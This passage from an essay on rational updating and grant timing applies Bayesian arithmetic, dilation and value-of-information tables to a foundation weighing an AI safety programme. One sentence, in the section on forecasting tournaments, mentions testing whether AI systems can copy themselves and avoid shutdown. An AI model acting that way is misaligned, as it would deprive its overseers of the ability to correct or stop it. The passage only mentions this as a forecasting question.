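For example, the staff think there is a 40% chance that the outside reviewer's report on the programme will be favourable. A favourable report would raise their credence in the hopeful reading from 50% to 57.5%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 45%. The weighted average is (0.4 × 0.575) + (0.6 × 0.45) = 50%, which is their current credence. The programme's expected value would rise to 13 or fall to 8, and the weighted average is again the current 10. If a director is sure that next month's reports will, on balance, make the programme look better, the staff should raise their estimate today.

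### Changes that a funder can see coming

The rule fixes only the average update, so a funder can often predict the direction of its next one. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% confident that her credence will rise by one percentage point and 1% confident that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

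People break the rule when they know roughly what is coming but don't fully account for it until it arrives. Carlsmith, writing when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, imagined someone who was 80% sure that it would be "scary smart". Seeing such a model would make this person 50% confident of an AI catastrophe, and seeing a disappointing one would make them 10% confident. Their credence today should therefore be (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 42%. But while the model is still years away, they might guess that they would be only 20% confident after seeing a scary smart model and 10% after a disappointing one, which gives 18%. If the model then turns out to be scary smart, their credence jumps to 50%, although they expected such a model.

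Someone else could profit from this. The person expects that, if the model turns out scary smart, they will think a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe is worth $20, so they would agree in advance to sell it for $30 in that case. But when the model does turn out scary smart, they value the ticket at $50.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In one report, he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together, these figures imply that if he saw such systems, he would be about 92% confident of surviving them. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

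The foundation's staff can check their own estimates in the same way. Suppose they value the programme at 10 units and think there is a 70% chance that next year's models will alarm them. They say they would value it at 16 if that happened and at 10 if it didn't. Weighted by probability, those values average 14.2 rather than 10, so at least one of their numbers is wrong. To keep the current value of 10, the 70% and the 16, they would have to value the programme at -4 if the models didn't alarm them.

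A person should also never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold, because those cases alone would then raise her expected future credence above her present one. This limit is very tight for small probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.00002% (he later called even that too generous). Someone who accepts that figure should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that her credence will ever reach 0.2%.

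The limit is looser for the value of a grant, which can be negative. If that value can't fall below -10, the limit depends on the estimate's distance from -10, so an estimate of 10 can have up to a two-thirds chance (20/30) of reaching 20.

Carlsmith thinks that people should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe, since they expect the evidence to support the truth. A sceptic about AI risk should expect to become more sceptical, and if she keeps getting more worried instead, something may be wrong. He allows for exceptions, including one from the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after a mile. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You can be 80% sure that no sign will appear and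 the risk will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position, and should expect to worry somewhat more before worrying less. The increase should still be small, and a person in the boat whose estimate jumps to 50% has either learned something new or was wrong before.

All this assumes that the later judgment deserves trust. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash is more likely once she is on board, but that gives her no reason to adopt that view at home. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI, but he calls this a judgment call. He also doesn't want people to defend an old estimate for the sake of consistency, and thinks that if last year's number was silly, they should say so and change it.

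### Count each source once

The first thing to check about a series is whether its arguments have a common source. Suppose five analysts each estimate the programme's value, and their errors are correlated because they all read the same forecasts. If each error has variance e² and each pair has correlation r, the average of n estimates has an error variance of

e² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent estimates has an error variance of e² / k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n correlated ones are worth:

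k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five estimates and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

Whether the analysts' errors are correlated can decide a grant. The foundation's prior had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 5, and its analyst's estimate of 30 had an error of 15. Suppose all five analysts arrive at 30. If their errors were independent, shrinking the average towards the prior would give 13.3 units, well above the fallback's 8. With a correlation of 0.6, it gives 7.7, slightly below the fallback. Commissioning more estimates of the same kind hardly helps, because any number of these analysts provides no more information than 1/0.6 = 1.7 independent ones. It would take 37 of them, all estimating 30, to raise the programme's value above the fallback's.

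The staff can trace each of five memos about AI safety back to its premises and see which memos would be undermined by the same false premise, though nobody can measure the correlation between them. If several memos all use Jones's guess about how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, together they provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

Separate benefits add up, unlike repeated estimates of the same benefit. For example, one argument may be that the programme produces software for hospitals, and another that it trains teachers. If both benefits depend on the grantee staying in business, the foundation will probably get both or neither. It can still add their expected values, provided each one already allows for the chance that the grantee fails.

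### Ask who chose the arguments

A colleague who presents three good arguments for the programme may also have found seven against it. Suppose she looked at ten independent considerations, each equally likely to be worth 3 units for the programme or 3 against, and she presents three favourable ones whenever she finds at least three. She can do this about 95% of the time, so staff learn little from hearing three. In those cases the ten considerations sum to 1.1 units on average, but staff who added up the arguments they heard would credit the programme with 9.

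If she brings only two favourable arguments, the other eight must have been unfavourable, and the total is 6 − 24 = −18 units. Hearing only two sound arguments for the programme is then strong evidence against it.

The staff therefore need to know how many considerations she looked at and what she would have done with an unfavourable one. If she had found only three and reported each regardless of its direction, the full 9 units would be right. If she can't say how many she looked at, the staff can ask her for the best argument against the programme. The committee's rule of sending one person to look for arguments on each side at least means that arguments for and against are selected in a similar way.

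This can happen even when advocates are honest, because people who already work on AI safety will hear more reasons to fund it than reasons not to.

### Hear them in a different order

Once the staff have decided how much weight each argument deserves, the order in which they heard the arguments shouldn't affect the result. In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Zhao's *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* proposes a similar condition for information of the form "this is at least as likely as that", but only for pieces that neither reinforce nor contradict each other. In a full Bayesian calculation, an argument may well deserve less weight because of the arguments that came before it, but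 the final credence is still the same whatever the order.

People often fail this test because they give too little weight to what they believed before. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) find in *Base-Rate Neglect* that such people's beliefs reflect the most recent signals. Suppose a director starts at even odds on the hopeful reading and hears two arguments, one that triples the odds and one that cuts them to a third. She should finish at 50%, because the two cancel out. If she gives her earlier log odds only half their proper weight at each update, she finishes at 63% when the favourable argument comes last and at 37% when it comes first. In the running case, she would value the programme at 15.4 or 4.6 units, so the grant would depend on which argument she heard last.

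Benjamin and colleagues also note that supporting evidence can make such a person less confident. If the same director starts at 90% and hears an argument that should multiply her odds by 1.5, she drops to 82%.

Changing the order of the arguments can also expose plain mistakes in a model. Suppose an analyst starts with an estimate of 10 units, then learns that the stakes are 50% higher and that the programme also yields the free software, worth 3 units. If the analyst applies the higher stakes first, the estimate rises to 15 and then to 18. If the analyst adds the software first and then multiplies the total by 1.5, the estimate rises to 13 and then to 19.5. The second result is wrong because higher stakes from AI don't make the software any more useful to hospitals. Staff who keep a list of arguments and recalculate from the original prior each time will catch errors like this more easily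 than staff who only adjust the latest figure.

### When the reasons for a cause change

A change in the arguments people give for a cause can be evidence too. Adamczewski describes such a change in AI safety in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. Early arguments, above all those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, combined a failure to give AI the right goals with a sudden jump in its abilities, and concluded that catastrophe was likely. Later writers dropped the sudden jump, or worried about misuse, war between great powers or competition that wears away human values. They generally set out these arguments in less detail, and Adamczewski found it hard to tell which ones motivated people. In January 2019, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* identified at least six serious arguments, each of which a person could believe without the others.

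A funder could explain a change in the arguments for AI safety spending in several ways. Newcomers may have joined the field because of the old arguments, found them weak and written better ones. The original proponents may have changed their minds. Or critics may have misread the old arguments, and the field may have only changed its emphasis. The first two explanations suggest that the original case was weaker than it looked, which counts slightly against the cause, but the third doesn't.

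Every active field revises its arguments, however, so revision counts against a cause only if there is more of it than one would expect if the cause were important. Suppose that 60% of important causes change their arguments this much within ten years, and so do 80% of unimportant ones. A funder who began at 50% should then move to 0.30 / 0.70 = 43%. The funder should make this adjustment only once. If it already knew that the arguments had changed when it formed its view, its starting estimate corresponds to the 43% and needs no further adjustment.

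The foundation should also check how confident supporters were after the old argument failed and before the new one appeared. If their confidence fell and then recovered with the new argument, it probably depended at least partly on the arguments. If it never changed, the belief may have rested on something that nobody wrote down.

A cause supported by six independent arguments can still be well supported if one of them fails. If each argument has a 20% chance of being right, there is a 74% chance that at least one is right. If all six depend on the same hidden assumption, that chance could be as low as 20%. People who already accept a conclusion are also good at finding more arguments for it, so the staff have to ask whether the six came from people who had already accepted the conclusion.

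More recently, some people who work on the long-run future have shifted their focus from human extinction to the concentration of power. Some of their reasons are evidence, such as current AI systems' ability to understand what people want, but others are not. Fear of concentrated power is easier to share with political allies than fear of extinction, which gives people a motive to stress it whether or not the risk has grown.

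### A test for overreaction

The path of a person's credences can show whether she is reacting too much to arguments, even if nobody knows how much each argument was worth. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who changes her mind a lot should, on average, become much less uncertain.

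The proof follows from conservation of expected evidence. If one update takes the credence from π to π′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

At the time of the update, 2π − 1 is known and π − π′ averages zero, so their product also averages zero. Adding up the updates gives the result for any period, even one that ends before the question is settled.

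For example, the credence that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

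Suppose a director's credence in the hopeful reading goes 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3. In the running example, this takes the programme from 2 units to 10 and back twice, so the foundation would reverse its grant four times. The movement is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, but the reduction in uncertainty is zero because her final credence is the same as her first.

A perfectly rational person can still have a path like this, because the equality holds only on average. From 0.3, the chance of reaching 0.5 can be as high as 0.6, if the alternative is falling to zero. From 0.5, the chance of dropping back to 0.3 can be as high as 5/7, if the alternative is certainty that the hopeful reading is right. Two round trips therefore have a probability of up to (0.6 × 5/7)² = 18%, so the path isn't significant evidence of overreaction at the usual 5% level. Its total movement is also less than the 0.21 that a Bayesian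 starting at 0.3 should expect by the time she knows the answer.

If the staff had named this pattern in advance, four round trips would have a probability of at most 3.4% and would be good evidence of overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin also give a limit on total movement that applies to any pattern. For someone who starts at 0.3 and eventually learns the truth, the limit is about 2.5, which would take 62 swings of this size to reach. Augenblick and Rabin describe such limits as very conservative and prefer to pool many paths and test whether the average excess is zero. Their rule of thumb is that the pooled movement should be at least 3, which would take 19 paths like the director's.

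Their test has three limitations. An update that starts from exactly 50% always scores zero, so a person who keeps moving from 50% to 75% would pass, even though that is clearly irrational. The test also can't show that one person moved too little, because a Bayesian may have had a long run of small, reassuring news. And it doesn't work on a single series of estimates in units, because nobody can tell whether a swing from 2 to 10 is large without knowing how far apart the possible values are. The staff should record probabilities as well as units.

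Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and forecasters whose probabilities moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large betting market on sports events, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

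Funders may be most likely to overreact to a series of modest arguments. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Foundation staff who follow that pattern would give each 3-unit argument too much weight and a decisive evaluation too little.

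### When evidence widens a range, or leaves it alone

A foundation with a set of probability distributions updates each one by Bayes' rule, and each obeys conservation of expected evidence. But the range of probabilities across the set can widen whatever the evidence turns out to be, a problem philosophers call dilation.

Suppose two AI safety programmes take rival approaches, only one of which is right, and a fair coin toss decided which programme got a strong team. The first programme's value lies in the people it trains, so it is worth 20 units with that team and nothing without it, whichever approach is right. Its expected value is therefore 10 on every distribution, which makes it better than the fallback.

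The staff have no settled view on which approach is right, and their credence in the first one ranges from 10% to 90%. A reviewer who has seen unpublished results now tells them that the strong team went to the right approach. The probability that the first programme has the team now equals the probability that its approach is right, so it also ranges from 10% to 90%, and the programme's expected value ranges from 2 to 18. The programme is no longer comparable with the fallback. The range would have been the same if the reviewer had said that the team went to the wrong approach, so the staff could predict, before asking, that they would lose their clear verdict whichever answer they got.

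Critics see this as a strong objection to using sets at all. Defenders can reply that the reviewer has tied a fair coin to a question the staff know very little about, and that the wider range accurately reflects this. I find the reply reasonable as an account of belief, but the foundation still has a grant to make. It can protect itself by choosing a plan before it asks the reviewer. Funding the first programme whatever the reviewer says is worth 2 units more than the fallback on every distribution. Declining after both answers is therefore a bad plan, even though maximality permits the foundation to decline after either one.

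Belief inertia is the opposite problem, in which a set is so wide that ordinary evidence never narrows it. Suppose a report arrives that is ten times likelier if the hopeful reading of the programme is right than if the gloomy one is:

| Credence in the hopeful reading before | After the report | Programme's value after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 53% to 99% | 11 to 30 |
| 1% to 99% | 9% to 99.9% | -6 to +30 |
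| Anything above 0% and below 100% | Anything above 0% and below 100% | -10 to +30 |

In the last row, every distribution has moved towards the hopeful reading, but the range is the same. This is because any credence after the report, however low, can be reached by updating from a lower credence that was already in the set. Even a hundred such reports would leave the range unchanged.

This matters for the foundation because admitting every possible mixture of the two readings gives its range of -10 to +30. If its staff mean to admit them all, they can still respond to an argument that adds 3 units to everything or rules out a way of doing harm, but they can't learn from a report that offers strong but inconclusive evidence. If they exclude credences below about 8%, one such report puts the programme ahead of the fallback across the whole range. They have to choose that cut-off before the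 report arrives, and they will find it hard to justify 8% over 5%.

Another remedy is to discard distributions that predicted the evidence badly. Suppose the report had an 80% probability under the hopeful reading and 8% under the gloomy one. The staff could drop every distribution that gave the report less than a fifth of the highest probability any distribution gave it. That removes credences in the hopeful reading below 11%, and after the update the programme is worth at least 12 units. This method uses the report twice, once to discard distributions and once to update the rest, and the choice of a fifth is as hard to defend as the 8%.

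### What a discovery implies about the undiscovered

Bayes' rule applies to possibilities the staff have already thought of. Some arguments raise a possibility they had missed, and philosophers call becoming aware of it awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus but overlooks the chance that it will become a pest itself.

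A funder can't predict which possibility she will discover next, because she would then already be aware of it. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn to recognise when they are likely to be missing something. One example they give is solar radiation management, a proposed way to cool the planet, whose proponents admit that today's science can't predict its effects on a global scale. Steele and Stefánsson accept that a discovery can change a person's beliefs radically and unpredictably, but they think the effects of expecting a discovery are fairly predictable and fit a model close to the standard Bayesian one.

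A discovery can also be evidence about what remains undiscovered, as in DiGiovanni's example of the advocate for digital minds. Suppose the staff think safety research is equally likely to be well mapped or poorly mapped. They would find a new way the research could do harm in 10% of years if it is well mapped, and in 60% if it is poorly mapped. If they find one this year, the probability that the field is poorly mapped rises from 50% to 86% (0.30 / 0.35). Even if they can patch the problem at no cost, they should now expect more surprises and widen the range of their estimate of the programme's value.

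Staff may also learn which way the surprises tend to go. Suppose the last five discoveries each lowered the programme's value by 2 units. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6/7 chance that the next one will lower the value too. If a good discovery would add 2 units, each new discovery should lower the estimate by about 1.4 units on average. By conservation of expected evidence, staff who expect three more discoveries should cut an estimate of 10 units to about 5.7 now, which is below the fallback.

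That calculation assumes that the past discoveries are a fair sample. If the staff had spent five years looking for ways the programme might backfire, finding five would be weak evidence about whether the next discovery will be good or bad. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has good grounds for such probabilities about the long-run future. A foundation that shares his doubt would widen its range of estimates rather than lower its estimate.

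### How far arguments have moved people

In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests methods of prediction, had people who disagree about AI risk exchange arguments at length. In the first, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing weak evidence, but less so if people were looking for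 evidence that confirmed their views about events too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them.

The second study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and dealt only with AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the participants, eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Both groups read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

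| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, but the two groups' odds changed by similar proportions, with the sceptics' rising by a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a quarter. At that rate, the groups would need many more such projects to converge.

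Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of doing humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave it 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected it in 2045.

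One of the best questions they found was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Under conservation of expected evidence, neither side can expect its own view to shift toward the other's, but each can expect the other's to shift toward its own, so the expected figure could have been larger.

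The sceptics' final figure was 0.12%, so they should see at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1.2%, and at most a 0.6% chance of it reaching the concerned group's 20%.

A commenter on the results argued that when a long argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is very strong evidence against the argument. It is some evidence, and a foundation should count it. How strong it is depends on how good the sceptics' judgment is on this subject. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. They did worse on AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems went on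 to achieve on three tests:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

In 2026 the institute again reported that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress, judging by recent test results. Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction can predict their next update and should make it now. But neither group forecast whether a safety grant would help, so even if the two groups had agreed completely, the programme's range could still have extended above and below 8.

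## Whether to investigate, wait or fund in stages

Forecasts of AI risk don't show whether a safety grant would help, but the foundation could pay for research on that question before it decides. *Value of information*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, explains that the value of such research depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be.

Suppose the foundation has precise credences, with a 55% chance that the programme is worth 30 units and a 45% chance that it is worth -10. Its expected value is 12, which is 4 more than the fallback. If the staff could learn for certain which reading was right, they would fund the programme only if it was worth 30, which is 22 more than the fallback. Their expected gain over always choosing the fallback would then be 0.55 × 22 = 12.1 units, which is 8.1 more than the 4 they would gain by funding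 the programme without that information.

A real study makes mistakes. Suppose it gives the right answer 75% of the time, whichever reading is true, and the foundation follows it. The advantage over the fallback is then

(0.55 × 0.75 × 22) − (0.45 × 0.25 × 18) = 7.05

The first term comes from funding a good programme and the second from funding a bad one by mistake.

| What the staff learn before deciding | Advantage over the fallback | Gain from learning |
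|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Which reading is right | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| The result of a study that is right 75% of the time | 7.05 | 3.05 |
| Whether an argument adds or subtracts 3 units | 4 | 0 |

The colleague's argument is worth nothing here because the foundation funds the programme whether the argument leaves it ahead by 7 units or by 1. If the programme had started only 1 unit ahead, the same argument would have been worth 1 unit.

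A study is also worthless if it is right less than about 60% of the time, because the programme would still look better than the fallback after an unfavourable result. At 75%, the study would be worth up to about $200,000 of the foundation's $1 million. If the foundation expected to put $10 million into similar work, the study would be worth up to about $2 million, because the foundation could use the result for all the grants.

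Research should therefore focus on the reasons for the uncertainty. A study of whether the grantee's work speeds up AI could bring the programme's expected value below 8, which a more exact estimate of the free software's value to hospitals almost certainly couldn't do.

### Fragile credences and hard questions

This is close to Lewis's advice about complex cluelessness. He thinks a person should form a best guess about an action's long-run effects, however uncertain, and act on it if she has to choose at once or has already thought about the question for a thousand years. The mistake is to think for a few minutes, decide that the long-run effects balance out, and stop when more thought would probably change her mind.

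Lewis uses this to explain the difference between simple and complex cluelessness. Nobody can find out which small bodily movements would prevent hurricanes, so credences about such effects are resilient and studying them is pointless. His credence that economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future is fragile. He expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thought would move his central estimate but reduce his remaining uncertainty only a little.

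An independent evaluation is worth more to a funder whose estimate is fragile. The foundation and the experienced funder both valued the programme at 6.6 units. An evaluation with an error of 5 is worth about 0.7 units to the foundation, because it could well lift the foundation's estimate above 8. The same evaluation is worth practically nothing to the experienced funder, whose estimate is more resilient.

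Lewis would prioritize questions by multiplying how much each one affects the total by how much an hour's work would improve the answer. He concludes that donors have spent too much effort on measurable effects, such as how many deaths a bednet charity prevents, and too little on large questions, such as the effects of growth. One reader objected that studying those large questions is a poor use of time even for people who care most about the distant future. If growth turned out to matter most, they should look for the best way to promote it, which is unlikely to be a bednet charity. This objection gives the foundation a reason to study questions that are relevant to many possible grants.

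All this assumes that people can make progress on such questions. The economist Phil Trammell describes a model in which a person's guesses are no better than random until they have thought for long enough, which might take thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis argues that the time needed is usually short, because forecasters' quick guesses are better than chance. If the time needed for AI safety is much longer, the foundation could pay for years of research and still be choosing at random.

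### Declining free evidence

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with precise credences never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the idea behind the proof. Someone who chooses without looking gets the option that is best on average. Someone who looks first can pick the best option for each possible result, and the average of those best values is at least as high. Looking is strictly better if it might change the choice. (*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain, for one way of updating.)

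"Free" here means that learning the information doesn't change the available options or the values of their outcomes. Learning who the murderer is before you read a detective novel isn't free, because it spoils the book. Nor is an evaluation free if it takes up the grantee's time or leads other donors to hold back.

The proof fails for people who hold a set of probability distributions. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, so its expected value is 1. If you learn which urn the coin picked, the expected value widens to a range from -1 (no black marbles in that urn) to +3 (all ten), an effect called dilation.

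A person who follows maximin would refuse the bet after learning which urn it is, and end up with nothing. She can predict this, so she would pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told. Bradley and Steele count this against maximin. Under maximality, she may take or refuse the bet after learning, and she doesn't know in advance which she will do.

They compare her to a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn. If this member alone made the later choice, learning the urn would be worth 1.5 to her, compared with 1 for betting without the information. But the committee might bet at the wrong time, and then learning the urn would be worth -0.5 to her. So the committee is allowed to look at the evidence, but it is also allowed to pay a little to avoid it. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires anyone to avoid free evidence, and argue that no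 plausible rule for sets of distributions does better.

That is weak guidance for a foundation deciding whether to read a finished report. The foundation can do better by agreeing on a plan before it opens the report, since the plan could always be to do what it would have done anyway. But the study also has to be accurate. If the staff's credence in the hopeful reading runs from 10% to 90%, the study must be right more than about 92% of the time for following it to beat both always funding the programme and always choosing the fallback on every distribution. The precise funder needed only 60%. Even perfect information is guaranteed to be worth only 1.8 units, because on the most hopeful distribution the foundation would nearly always have funded the programme anyway.

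DiGiovanni's more basic objection is that research is itself an action with unforeseen effects. In an example quoted in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, someone spends her free time studying whether an intervention is robust instead of reflecting on virtue ethics. The study draws her attention to certain strategies, and she attempts something worse than she otherwise would have. Saving money could also backfire if other donors copied the foundation and missed a short-lived opportunity.

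*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* answers that learning works in broadly the same way in many fields, so a claim that it fails only when the goal is the impartial good needs explaining. It concedes that learning takes resources and that evidence can widen a range of estimates, but argues that a few stories of learning gone wrong aren't enough to undermine it in general. DiGiovanni allows that much more evidence and better models might one day make some actions comparable, though he thinks getting them would be very hard. For a foundation that already reads reports and meets grantees, the side effects of one more study seem small beside those of the $1 million grant. But that comparison is itself a judgment about unforeseen effects, and DiGiovanni would ask what justifies it.

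### The Learning Trap

*The Learning Trap*, a July 2026 entry in the critiques competition, uses simulations to argue that cluelessness persists partly because clueless people don't act. According to its authorship note, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote all of it, including the argument and code. Dan Pandori, a software engineer, chose this line of critique from several the model proposed. He says he reproduced the results and endorses the argument.

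In the first simulation, agents choose 500 times between ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. About half the interventions are harmful, and trying one gives a noisy reading of its value. The essay reports these averages over 300 runs:

| Agent | How it chooses | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Draws a possible value for each intervention from its current beliefs and takes the highest, if above zero | About 661 |
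| Free-picker | Holds a set of distributions and picks at random among options that nothing beats across the set | About 670 |
| Defaulter | Holds the same set, but acts only if an intervention's worst expected value is above zero | 0 |
| Random chooser | Picks any intervention | Near 0 |

The defaulter never acted in any run because its ranges were too wide, and they stayed wide because it never acted. The free-picker started with the same beliefs, but trying options narrowed its choice from eleven to fewer than two by the hundredth step.

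In the second simulation, which has one decision and no feedback, acting on a precise best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay says critics of the unawareness argument should concede this. But the guess was designed to be uncorrelated with the truth, so the result isn't evidence for or against Lewis's claim that people's guesses are better than chance.

The third model compares staying in a familiar field, worth 1 unit per step, with entering an unfamiliar one. If the new field is favourable, it is worth 2 units per step. If it is harmful, entering costs 50 units once and the agent then goes back. Over T steps, exploring gains about T units in the first case and loses about 51 in the second, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the field is favourable exceeds

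51 / (T + 51)

This threshold is 84% for 10 steps, 34% for 100 and 9% for 500. An agent whose probability ranges from 15% to 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 steps, whichever distribution is right.

DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He also thinks the third model overestimates how much exploring reveals. Exploring often turns up some new considerations, but the model assumes it turns up every consideration that determines whether an action does more good than harm.

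His last objection is that nobody knows T, the time left to benefit from what one learns. If T could be anything from 100 to 500 steps, exploring at a probability of 15% is worth between about -28 and +32 units, and the options are incomparable again. Pandori replied that they disagree about how much people can learn, which he considers an empirical question.

The simulations illustrate a mechanism but aren't evidence about real grants. In the first one, the feedback directly measures what the agent wants to maximise, whereas a safety funder gets no such measurement.

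### What waiting costs

If the foundation waits a year before deciding, it keeps its money and may learn something, but the programme may have less effect by then. The table shows the largest share of the programme's effects, good and bad, that a year's delay could remove while still leaving the precise funder better off waiting.

| How often the evidence from waiting is right | Gain if delay costs nothing | Largest loss worth accepting |
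|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.0 | 11% |
| 75% | 3.05 | 27% |
| 100% | 8.1 | 49% |

Suppose the programme takes three years to train researchers, who are then useful until transformative AI arrives. If transformative AI is 13 years away, a year's delay cuts their useful time from ten years to nine, a loss of 10%. If it is five years away, the same delay cuts their useful time from two years to one, a loss of 50%, so the foundation shouldn't wait even for a perfect answer.

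When the date is uncertain, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both the probability of each timeline and how much a strategy would achieve in it. If the staff think the two dates equally likely, waiting for a study that is right 75% of the time reduces the expected useful time from six years to five, a loss of 17%, but is still worthwhile. If each year of work does five times as much good or harm on the short timeline, the loss is 30% and the foundation should decide now.

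Donors who expect AI to change everything disagree sharply about whether to wait. MacAskill argues that large donors should invest now and give most of their money once AI is driving its own rapid progress. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft of his argument suggested such a donor might give about 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, and puts the figure at 30–50% instead. Part of the reason is that other donors are already invested in AI, so their money will grow too. In an example from the version on Manifund's newsletter, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the resulting $10 billion is only 1% of the $1 trillion given that year. The example assumes that impact depends only on a donor's share of total funding,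 which is a rough guide at best.

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) models a donor who wants to give the same amount every year until AI makes the money irrelevant, but doesn't know when that will be. The earlier *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used a toy model to recommend spending 5% a year for the first decade if the timeline was a decade, and nothing for the first 50 years if the median timeline was 100 years. A funder who is unsure whether its spending helps or harms can't simply adopt the spending rate from such models, because faster spending also brings any harm sooner.

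The same goes for the claim in *We need unhobbled donors* that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. The claim is persuasive for organisations that need years to train people and earn policymakers' trust, provided their work does good. A foundation that assigns a 45% probability to the gloomy reading has more to gain from waiting, if it can learn something in the meantime.

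Waiting may not give the foundation better evidence. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that donors will be wiser in a year mainly because of what people do in the meantime, and that spending more now lets everyone learn more. So before it decides to wait, the foundation should name the evidence it expects and who will produce it. If that evidence would come only from the programme's own work, waiting would delay the work without providing any of the evidence.

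### Paying in stages

A staged grant can produce that evidence. The foundation might give $200,000 now and the other $800,000 in a year if the first stage meets conditions agreed beforehand. This gives the foundation option value, which is the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

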